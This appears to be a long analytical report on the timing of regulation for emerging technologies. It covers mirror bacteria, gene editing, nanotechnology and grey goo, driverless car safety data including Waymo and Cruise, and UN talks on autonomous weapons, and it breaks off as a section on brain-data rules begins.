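Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones and sees little reason to raise an alarm before the technology exists. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria. He considers drug-resistant germs a greater threat.

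These objections are reasons to think disaster is less likely, but a ban on mirror bacteria can be worthwhile even if the probability is low. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, points out that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and of little use. Chemists can make many of the molecules without a living mirror cell. Suppose that never building mirror bacteria would mean losing $1 billion of benefits, and that a release would do $10 trillion of damage. A ban that prevented a release would then be worthwhile if the chance of a release without it were above 1 in 10,000. To oppose the ban on these figures, Perrin and Ellington would have to be more than 99.99% sure that no release would happen.

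The sceptics' case is much stronger against wider restrictions. Scientists disagree about whether anyone should make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Making one would bring scientists closer to a mirror cell but could also make medicines cheaper to manufacture. If a ban would forgo $100 billion and remove only a tenth of the danger, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 10%. Perrin's doubts could easily change the decision about whether to impose it.

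Oehm would still stop well short of a complete mirror cell, because if a rule forbids only the last step, one small breach could lead to disaster. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes starting with a global moratorium on research intended to produce mirror cells. International conferences could then debate ribosomes and other shared tools. This order is sensible because hardly anyone would have to give up current work at the first stage.

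Researchers can also check some of Perrin's claims without taking the risk under debate. Fady's organisation offers grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. The results could justify looser or tighter limits. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life. Earlier detection would help contain a leak inside a laboratory, but might do little once the organism had spread in soil or the sea.

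Enforcement is still weak. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, according to Huxiu. Some experts want to add a ban to the Biological Weapons Convention or limit how much mirror DNA companies may sell. A sales limit would have to apply to every customer, but the current US policy on screening DNA orders covers only federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

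RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because secrecy would not work and would make rivals suspicious. Withholding research has made a rival suspicious before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission. *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts that Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, concluded that a bomb was a serious possibility and pressed their government harder. Openness draws attention to the danger, but an attacker today would still face years of unsolved technical problems.

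### What made restraint workable

Stated norms did not prevent the most famous breach in biotechnology. In October 2015 a UNESCO panel said that doctors should edit human genes only "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The news took the world by surprise, according to *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (Saez, 2018). A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Prominent scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, and three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but no worldwide treaty imposes one. By late 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced research towards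 editing embryos, although Congress bars US regulators from considering clinical trials that would lead to a birth.

Four conditions help to explain why restraint held in some cases better than in others.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Enhanced pathogens | Mirror bacteria | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, a small number of laboratories | No, laboratories in many countries | Yes, no known project | No, a skilled team with a fertility clinic could try |
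| Shared funders | Mostly public | Partly | Mostly public so far | No, private money is available |
| Clear object | Fairly clear | No | Clear for a whole cell, disputed for its parts | Yes |
| Cheap substitute | Weakened bacteria and artificial genes | Disputed | Mirror molecules made by chemists | For most couples, testing embryos for disease |

Heritable editing shows that restraint can fail even when everyone knows what the norm forbids and a good substitute exists. Most couples who carry an inherited disease could already have healthy children by having their embryos tested. He Jiankui broke the norm anyway, because one determined team could do the work and no shared funder could stop it. Public funders do have power over research on enhanced pathogens, but they keep failing to define what they want to stop.

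Four cases are too few to prove which condition matters most. Recombinant DNA also turned out to be fairly safe, which helped. If the early tests had gone badly, universities and companies would have had to give up a valuable technology permanently, and the voluntary agreement might have collapsed.

Mirror bacteria meet most of the conditions today, but may not for long. The UN advisory board expects cheaper methods to increase the number of people who could try to build a mirror bacterium. Funders can refuse support now without closing any laboratories. Once companies have invested in mirror ribosomes, governments will find it much harder to stop research at an earlier stage.

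## What did early concern about nanotechnology achieve?

Before people debated mirror bacteria, they debated another self-copying danger that nobody could yet build. Around 2000, many people feared that tiny machines would multiply out of control, and nobody has built one since. But the debate also led scientists to examine ordinary nanoscale particles, some of which are hazardous.

### Two meanings of one word

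The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He used it for molecular assemblers, still theoretical machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In his example, a machine that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself would become about 68 billion machines in ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first. Sarewitz and Woodhouse, in *Small Is Powerful*, quote his warning that artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a fear that became famous as "grey goo".

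Most researchers and companies used "nanotechnology" for something more ordinary, materials with very small parts, such as silver particles that kill bacteria and carbon nanotubes, which are strong, light cylinders of carbon atoms. The concern is that small particles may reach parts of the body that larger grains cannot, and that they have more surface on which to react. Cutting a grain into cubes a thousandth as wide gives the same mass a thousand times the surface. These materials cannot copy themselves. The amount in the world grows only as fast as factories make them, so a government that finds a problem can still limit it.

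### Could assemblers work?

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that Drexler's book had drawn him into the field. But he thought assemblers were impossible, and feared that talk of their dangers would undermine public support for nanotechnology. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men argued about assemblers.

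Smalley had earlier objected that a machine would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they too are made of atoms, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole reactive molecules into position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

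Smalley responded to this comparison by arguing that enzymes need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together only where intended, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

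Drexler won the argument about fingers, since his design did not use them. Smalley's point about unwanted reactions was harder to answer, because only experiments could show how many there would be. Drexler offered calculations, which may show that a machine breaks no physical law but not that anyone can build it. Smalley did not prove that assemblers were impossible either.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but could not produce very complex objects because it has no way to correct errors. For example, if each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a product with a million joints will be perfect about 37% of the time, but one with ten million joints will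 be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee also considered more elaborate factories of the kind Drexler had in mind. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it found their reliability very hard to predict and saw no experiments that could support a prediction. Drexler co-founded the institute, which welcomed the committee's call for experiments.

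Twenty years later, researchers can do parts of what Drexler described. By 2004, an Australian project had used the tip of a scanning probe microscope to help place single phosphorus atoms in silicon, and a Sydney company now builds experimental quantum processors with this technique. Biochemists use AI to design new proteins, and Drexler had listed protein engineering as one route to assemblers. But nobody has built a machine that can make a wide range of products atom by atom, let alone one that can copy itself. Kurzweil (2003) had predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease.

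The National Research Council's committee was more cautious. It calculated that the smallest features on chips would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if chip makers kept halving their size every five years. At that rate, the narrowest wires on a chip would now be about 6 nanometres wide, but they are still about 10.

### From grey goo to nanoparticles

In January 2003 ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had long criticised genetically modified crops, raised the alarm about both molecular manufacturing and nanomaterials in *The Big Down* (2003). It argued that molecular manufacturing should not go ahead, "even in the laboratory", until society broadly understood it and had assessed it. Nanomaterials were already in production, and ETC Group wanted governments to halt commercial manufacture of new ones at once and begin a worldwide review. In April, the group's *Size Matters!*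 (2003) called for a moratorium on synthetic nanomaterials that companies and laboratories were making without safety tests.

ETC Group was right that companies were increasing production before anyone had tested the effects. But a moratorium that lasted until there was "broad societal understanding" might never have ended, because no one can check whether that condition has been met. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* objected that the group's director, Pat Mooney, wanted to delay technologies that he believed could end hunger and disease.

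Greenpeace took a more moderate position that July, when it published *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (Arnall, 2003), a survey it had commissioned from Imperial College London. In the foreword, Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, described self-copying machines as a distant prospect. He was more worried about new materials, and wanted them treated as hazardous until shown otherwise. The US government was spending $710 million on nanotechnology, but only $500,000 of that, less than 0.1%, went to assessing environmental impact.

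The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (December 2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. It also required the national programme to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns, consult the public and, where possible, make this work part of laboratory research. It ordered a separate study of whether self-replicating machines and their release into nature needed standards or guidelines.

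In Britain the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were already investigating nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), moved the discussion from grey goo to nanoparticles. Five years later, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected opinions on the report. Anthony Seaton, a doctor who had served on the working group, recalled that its physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles. The medical risks were harder to judge, because nobody knew much about how such small particles affect cells. The group therefore compared them to familiar hazards, likening nanotubes to asbestos fibres and rounder nanoparticles to the particles in polluted air.

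The working group wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances and to require safety assessments before companies used them in consumer products. It also recommended a centre to research the risks, and a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean polluted groundwater until more was known about their effects. Five years later, Britain still had no such centre, the government had provided almost no new money for research on the hazards, and 45 sites around the world were releasing nanoparticles into soil and groundwater. Andrew Maynard, who had led US government research on nanotechnology safety, complained to the Responsible Nano Forum that everyone knew about the working group's report but nobody took the time to read it.

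### Anticipatory governance

The US act also paid for an experiment in managing a technology while it is still easy to change. The National Science Foundation had planned one $13 million centre to study nanotechnology and society, but split the money, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes the Arizona centre's method, which combined three activities.

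One of them, which the centre called foresight, was a form of scenario analysis. Staff wrote short scenes about future products and asked laboratory scientists to remove technical mistakes. In one workshop they explored possible futures with a team developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the team changed the focus of its research. Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics applies to such scenes, but Guston wrote them because the products then on sale showed little sign of the revolution that justified most public spending on nanotechnology.

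In 2008, the centre brought together panels of ordinary citizens in six parts of the United States to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. It also ran monthly public talks that drew 40 to 50 people each.

The most unusual activity was integration, which put social scientists inside laboratories. Ten doctoral students carried out 20 laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia. As the scientists made decisions about their experiments, the students asked them what alternatives they had considered and who might be affected. In *STIR*, an annual report on the project, Fisher and Guston (2012) wrote that new policies could influence the content of research itself, "presumably for the better".

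There is little evidence that it was for the better. Guston reports that scientists became more aware of the social side of their work, changed some laboratory practices and often stayed in touch with the students. However, these are the centre's own findings, and without a comparison with similar laboratories that had no visitor, it is hard to know which changes would have happened anyway. *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) later reviewed the centre, but Guston and Fisher were among the reviewers. The review mainly considered whether scientists had become more reflective and responsive, rather than whether anyone had made a safer product. Federal funding for both centres ended in 2015, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme.

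### Nanotubes and asbestos

Toxicologists could check the 2004 report's warning more directly. Long asbestos fibres are dangerous partly because the cells that clear debris from the body cannot swallow them. The cells die or release chemicals that cause inflammation, and the fibres stay in place. If nanotubes behaved the same way, long, straight ones should do harm and short or tangled ones should not.

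Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008. They injected mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or soot-like carbon particles. They chose the abdominal cavity because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. The long nanotubes caused inflammation within a day and clumps of scar-forming cells within a week, much like long asbestos fibres. The short or tangled nanotubes had little effect.

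The experiment showed that shape mattered, so manufacturers could reduce the danger by making shorter or more tangled tubes. It lasted only a week, so it did not show that nanotubes cause cancer. It also did not show that people would breathe in enough long fibres for them to reach the lining of the lungs.

In a study published in 2016, Japanese researchers came closer to workplace conditions by having rats breathe one long, stiff type of nanotube for two years. Male rats developed more lung cancers at 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air, but none of the rats developed mesothelioma in the lining of the lungs. That concentration was 200 times the limit of 1 microgram that the US workplace safety institute had recommended in 2013. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes this type as possibly carcinogenic and considers the evidence on other nanotubes too weak to classify them.

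In July 2009 Maynard wrote that, as far as he knew, new engineered nanomaterials had harmed nobody. A month later Chinese doctors described seven women who had developed severe lung damage after working with a spray that contained nanoparticles. Two of them had died. Other scientists doubted that the particles had caused the damage, because the workshop was badly ventilated and the women had also breathed in other chemicals. No epidemic has followed, but this is only mildly reassuring, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and companies have made nanotubes in large quantities for only about 20 years.

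### The rules that followed

| Year in force | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | US | The Environmental Protection Agency announces that it may treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, which companies must report before making them |
| 2013 | EU | Cosmetics makers must mark nanomaterials on the label |
| 2014 | EU | Food makers must do the same |
| 2017 | US | Companies must report what they know about the nanoscale chemicals they make, but need not run new tests |
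| 2020 | EU | Companies must supply specific safety data on the nanoscale forms of the chemicals they register |
| 2022 | EU | A ban on the white colouring titanium dioxide in food takes full effect |

The EU rule of 2020 is probably the most important of these, because it makes companies produce evidence. It came 16 years after the British working group recommended treating nanoparticles as new substances. An argument about definitions caused part of the delay. David Santillo, a Greenpeace scientist, told the Responsible Nano Forum in 2009 that nanotube makers were trying to avoid separate registration by arguing that some nanotubes were just rolled-up graphite. He also warned that legal thresholds based on weight could be meaningless for such light materials. The EU kept its threshold, so a company that makes or imports less than a tonne of a substance a year still does not have to register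 it.

The titanium dioxide ban is more precautionary. European food scientists could not rule out that the colouring, which is partly nanoparticles, damages DNA. British advisers looked at the same evidence and were not persuaded. Sweets and sauces don't need a whitener, so the ban does little harm even if the colouring turns out to be safe.

### Was the concern worth its cost?

The work on nanoparticles seems to have been good value. The two university centres received $11.2 million over five years, about 0.3% of what Congress authorised for nanotechnology over four years. Research on health and environmental safety cost about $100 million a year in the United States by 2012, roughly 5% of federal nanotechnology spending. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, so that research would pay for itself if it prevented about ten deaths a year. Nobody can show that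 it has, but asbestos kills many thousands of people a year, and with nanoparticles scientists identified the dangerous shape before any known cluster of disease, early enough for factories to control the dust.

It is less clear whether fear of grey goo deserves the credit. Seaton thought the 2004 report had calmed a conflict that could have seriously hindered the technology, and public alarm about self-copying machines was part of that conflict. But much of the British research came from specialists in asbestos and air pollution who already had grants and organised themselves without special funding. They might have studied nanotubes even if Drexler had never written his book.

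Critics have a point that years of attention were wasted on assemblers in newspapers and novels, but official bodies gave the subject little time. The British working group dismissed it fairly quickly, and the US act contains only a few lines about it. The physicist Richard Jones described nearly the opposite problem to the Responsible Nano Forum. He said that because research on toxicity started late, unanswered safety questions dominated public debate and crowded out discussion of what nanotechnology might do in the long term.

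A moratorium would have been a much worse choice than research. The COVID-19 vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna rely on synthetic fat nanoparticles, which took many years to develop. A broad halt in 2003 could have delayed the vaccines, though one limited to loose nanotubes in consumer goods would have done little harm.

The optimists were at least as wrong as the pessimists about timing. Sarewitz and Woodhouse observed that Joy's fears were no less reasonable as extrapolations than the promoters' promises, and that he had no research funding to gain by voicing them. Assemblers may still be built, and one result of the early debate would then be useful. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix set out the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-copying machines. If they are right, a government could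 ban free-roaming replicators without giving up most of what assemblers might make.

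## What are the costs of moving early and of waiting in robotics?

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities, and armies are starting to use weapons that can choose their own targets. Regulating either technology at the wrong time could lead to deaths. If officials keep driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, people will die in crashes that the cars could have prevented. But if they wait for evidence before regulating autonomous weapons, armies may come to depend on the weapons before any rule exists.

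### The RAND simulation

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, used a computer model to compare two policies for driverless cars in the United States. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delays sales until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The user of the model chooses how fast the cars spread and improve, how much people drive, whether ordinary cars also become safer, and whether owners can upgrade older driverless cars. In simplified form, the lives saved in a year are

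deaths without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × their safety advantage.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 5% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save 185 lives a year. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit therefore comes long after launch, and depends more on how soon the cars improve and spread than on how safe the first ones are.

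RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that the researchers examined.

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Almost perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
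| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting led to 520,000 more deaths in this example, or 26,000 for each year of delay, even though buyers accepted the safer cars more quickly. In the long run, waiting did not save more lives in any of the 500 futures, and at best the two policies led to similar numbers of deaths.

This result assumes that the cars learn mainly by driving. If developers could make the cars much safer without wide use, waiting would do little harm, but Kalra and Groves considered that implausible. The 500 futures are also combinations of inputs that they chose. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

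### Missed promises and the Waymo record

Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed their target dates for driverless cars. In 2016 Ford said it would put cars without steering wheels into ride services by 2021. In 2017 General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have driverless taxis on the road the next year. A strict safety rule leads to more deaths only if it holds back a car that is ready, so for most of this period such a rule would have led to far fewer deaths than the RAND example suggests.

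Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and served more than ten cities by mid-2026. Two studies compare its cars with human drivers, one by Waymo and one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The institute summarised its results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

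| | Waymo | Insurance Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million in five areas | About 50 million in four cities |
| Human comparison | Police crash records from the same areas, adjusted for unreported injury crashes and for where the taxis drive | Police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same places and years |
| Outcome | Crashes that injured anyone | Crashes serious enough to report to the police |
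| Crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 1.28 and 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 79% to 85% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, about 183 in the first study and 64 in the second. They don't account for errors in the figures for human drivers. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. That figure is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

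The two studies agree more closely than the table suggests. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. But the institute's results varied by city. According to Collision Repair Mag, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there by then, a distance in which human drivers would have about two such crashes.

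The institute's study is only partly independent, because it relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies wrote. The researchers also had to judge which minor crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

Another problem is that about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the crash reports of all American operators. Among the more serious driverless crashes, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger on board and 14% of those without. As a rough correction, if the empty cars had carried passengers and injured people as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

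Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit them, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Sudden braking doesn't seem to explain the difference, though some critics suspect that driverless cars avoid blame by stopping short and letting others hit them. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Insurance Institute found other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of cars with human drivers.

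The evidence on whether driverless cars reduce deaths is still weak. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that developers could not drive enough test miles to show this before release. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Its figures also exclude motorways and include almost no driving in snow.

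Even with these limits, the record casts doubt on one of the RAND assumptions. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars have driven less than one ten-thousandth of that distance in total. Yet they became far safer than human drivers on the streets they serve. This shows that developers can make large gains without wide use. Waiting therefore does less harm than in the RAND example, though that doesn't make it the better choice. Waymo also took a middle course between the two policies, starting in a small area and expanding as its results came in.

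### Why one accident can stop a fleet

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped, but then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

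One such accident cannot show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in the parts of San Francisco it serves have a crash with a serious injury about once every 2.6 million miles. But the accident did reveal a fault in the software, which failed to recognise that a person was under the car. Every Cruise taxi could have made the same mistake, whereas one driver's error reveals little about other drivers. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the accident with federal regulators. Suspending the permits was reasonable because officials could not rely on what the company told them.

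Public reactions can still be out of proportion to the danger. Newspapers can name a person injured by a robot, but nobody knows who would have died if humans had driven the same trips. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

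Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against a fairly safe self-driving car could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the best time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Suppose releasing them five years earlier creates a chance *p* of an accident that sets every company back ten years. Early release then gains 5 − 10*p* years on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 50%. If the cars save 26,000 lives a year, early release would save 130,000 lives with no risk of a backlash, but only 26,000 on average if *p* were 40%.

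The backlash against Cruise was narrower than Kalra had feared. California suspended Cruise's permits but let Waymo continue. Similarly, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber stopped its tests and later sold its self-driving business, but other companies carried on. Regulators can limit the damage from a bad accident if they license each company separately and have enough data to tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one.

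### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

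| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Members agree to hold talks |
| 2014 to 2016 | Experts meet informally three times |
| 2016 | Members set up a formal group of government experts |
| 2023 | Members ask the group to work out elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it will be binding |
| September 2026 | The group adopts its final report by consensus |
| November 2026 | Members agree to draw up a possible agreement by 2028 |

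Many supporters of new rules want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war and regulate the rest, and before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*; United Nations, 2025). According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final text leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

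Members of the convention decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners mostly blamed Russia for the weak result, and that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably.

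Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, but it made the weapon much less acceptable. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure to leave in a war, and more pressure if the weapons proved very effective.

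### Deployment during the talks

Armies did not wait for diplomats to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without an operator had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. Campaigners say that such weapons have since been used to attack in a few conflicts, though no army uses them widely. Armies have a strong reason to give drones more autonomy, because a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

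The United States is reorganising its forces around this kind of technology. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and start operations by 1 October 2027.

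The new command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command would cover remotely controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, so its creation does not show that the United States will let drones choose human targets. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. The command is due to start work before the deadline for the Geneva talks, and by 2028 it will have staff, suppliers and a budget that depend on autonomous systems.

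### The case for an early ban

The Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert group, warned in March 2026 that if states wait, technology will overtake them. A ban is easiest to agree before armies have bought the weapons and planned their defence around them. Cheap drones also spread quickly, so a late ban might have to cover militias as well as states. Responsibility is another concern, because if a drone kills a family by mistake, its commander, programmer and manufacturer can each blame the others. A fault in shared software could also cause the same mistake in thousands of drones before anyone notices.

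In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into general use. The ban has held well, but it was unusually easy to accept because it covered one clearly defined weapon of limited military value and left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy is harder to single out, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one and an inspector might see no difference.

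### The case against writing rules too soon

Opponents of an early ban on autonomous weapons argue that nobody knows which uses of autonomy will be harmful. Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A broad ban could forbid such defences. The United States has also argued that autonomous weapons may hit their targets more accurately and so spare civilians. A machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and an army can risk losing it to check who is inside a building.

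Diplomats faced a similar question at The Hague in 1899, when they banned dropping explosives from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier wanted the ban to last only five years. Bombing from balloons was very inaccurate then, but he thought better aircraft might one day strike precisely and shorten battles. The conference accepted the limit. Several great powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. Crozier was right that the technology would change, but the expiry date left civilians without this protection during the war.

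Greater accuracy would not guarantee fewer deaths either. Suppose 10% of an army's strikes under human control hit the wrong people, but only 5% of its autonomous strikes do. If autonomous drones are so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, 100 strikes with 10 mistakes become 300 strikes with 15. Increased use is much less likely to cancel out the safety benefit of driverless cars. If every car were as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, cars would have to travel more than five times as far before the number of injury crashes increased.

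The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower rule than a ban on all autonomy. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and limit the others. Ships could still use autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles, and the rule depends less on forecasts about accuracy than a full ban would. Its main drawback would arise if autonomous weapons proved better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. States could address this by reviewing the ban regularly, provided it stayed in force until they agreed to change it.

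### Why the two cases differ

| | Driverless cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Passengers and other road users, who also gain from safer roads | Mostly enemy soldiers and civilians, who have no say in the decision |
| How fast does evidence arrive? | Within months, from crash reports that companies must file | Slowly, because armies keep records secret and enemies dispute what happened |
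| Can anyone withdraw the technology? | A regulator can suspend a fleet within weeks | Each state decides for itself, and may refuse if its rivals continue |

An army that deploys autonomous weapons protects its own soldiers while much of the risk falls on other people, so it has reason to adopt them sooner than would be best for everyone. A driverless taxi company also puts outsiders at risk, but victims can sue it and the city can ban its cars.

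Evidence about self-driving cars now arrives quickly enough to guide decisions. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and added about 50 million in the next three months. That is as many as in the entire period that the Insurance Institute studied. A regulator who allows a small fleet can therefore learn within a year or two whether to allow a larger one. Waiting for a war to provide similar evidence about autonomous weapons would mean letting people die first, and the evidence might still not show what caused their deaths.

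States could improve the evidence on autonomous weapons without first agreeing on a ban. They could require each weapon to record what it detected, who authorised its use and why it fired, and let independent investigators examine the records after an attack. They could also require every system to keep a working manual mode, so that an army could switch off the autonomy if it found a serious fault and still use the weapon. Armies have their own reasons to want both measures, since a drone that attacks the wrong target may also attack its own side.

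## Should rules for technologies of the mind come before their wide use?

Lawmakers who wait for proof of harm from cognotechnology could wait a long time, because a person may never find out that a company has sold their brain recordings. Chile, several US states and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, have already made rules for devices that few people own. The case for early limits on collecting and selling brain data is strong, but it is much weaker for a Chilean bill that could keep treatments from patients.

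### What the devices can do

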